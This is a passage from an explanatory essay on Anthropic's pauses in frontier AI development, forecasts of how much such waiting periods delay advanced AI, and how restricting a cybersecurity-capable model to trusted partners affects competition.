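Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader there asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and was moving on to later stages, as it would have anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as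 cover.

An employee could expose a false schedule, and investors could sue a listed company that misled them about one, but neither would reveal much about the company's motive. Anthropic had been spending heavily on short-term computing, so six weeks without a large pretraining run might have freed chips for paying customers. The delay could have helped its finances in December but reduced its sales later in 2027, when the next model would come out. OpenAI's September delay also reduced the risk of falling behind.

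In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this is sometimes true but says the company has at other times chosen differently or been forced into its decision. The November delay looks more voluntary than the summer pause, although nobody outside Anthropic has the information to be sure.

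### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, used a simulation to estimate that the delay would slow AI progress, and so postpone dangerous capabilities, by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models and apply what they learn to the January run, which should produce a better model than the November one would have. But they lose six weeks of the new model's help with their work. If that help would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set them back about two and a half days. The 6% is illustrative and does not come from Lifland's simulation.

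The forecast estimates how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how well prepared Anthropic will be for its next model. If the company needed six weeks to secure the weights and would otherwise have started training without that protection, the delay kept training from starting six weeks before the protection was ready. It did very little to help safeguards keep pace with capabilities, because capabilities across the industry kept growing almost as fast as before.

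Anthropic's second commitment is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Anthropic can still sell the model or use it for safety research during that time, so the wait is less of a burden than a 14-day delay to release would be.

The 14-day wait is shorter than six weeks, but forecasters expect it to have more effect if Anthropic repeats it with every model while AI is speeding up its own development. Lifland estimated the delay to two milestones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The longer wait in the table is the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed making a legal requirement.

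| Wait after each new model | AI does all AI research | AI can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

These figures depend on a model of events that have not happened, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. They all assume that during each wait, research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

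Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, and progress halts completely during each wait, the policy delays that model by 84 days. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate and argues that a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Lifland is more positive, partly because the experiment lets a developer practise a rule that governments might later require for much longer periods.

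The 14-day rule would be hard for outsiders to check. An engineer might use the new model to fix a bug in software that both safety and capability teams use, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the rule allows that. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal usage records could at least see which teams used the model during those two weeks.

### Who gets a restricted model

Limiting a dangerous model to trusted users also affects competition, because the easiest organisations to trust are often large and well known. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". Those companies could fix their products with a tool their smaller rivals couldn't buy, then sell the products as more secure. Amazon had a further advantage because it had invested in Anthropic and sold access to the model.

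The main argument for the limited release is that everybody depends on these companies' software. When Apple repairs an operating system, a two-person firm that uses it becomes safer too. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have given attackers the same tool on the same day, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to find and fix many. Access also reached beyond the largest companies, as the test on curl shows.

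Restricting a model gives defenders only a head start. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a downloadable model as good at hacking as April's Mythos Preview would arrive around October or November. The early access was most useful for flaws that companies could fix, and their customers could patch, before then.

The argument is weaker for software that only a small company writes and uses, since no Glasswing partner has much reason to check it. The general release of Fable 5 did not put that company on equal terms with the partners either. Fable 5's hacking filters send defenders' questions, as well as attackers', to Opus 4.8, while the partners use Mythos 5 without those filters. The distillation filter can keep dangerous abilities out of models with weaker safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic's position by making it harder for a competitor to catch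 up cheaply.

Anthropic plans to reduce the inequality by letting security organisations apply to a trusted access programme. The programme's effect on competition will depend on who qualifies. A small firm that defends hospitals could get in if Anthropic judges applicants by the systems they protect and how securely they handle the model. If Anthropic instead requires a large security department or an existing contract, the programme will keep favouring the companies that had access first.
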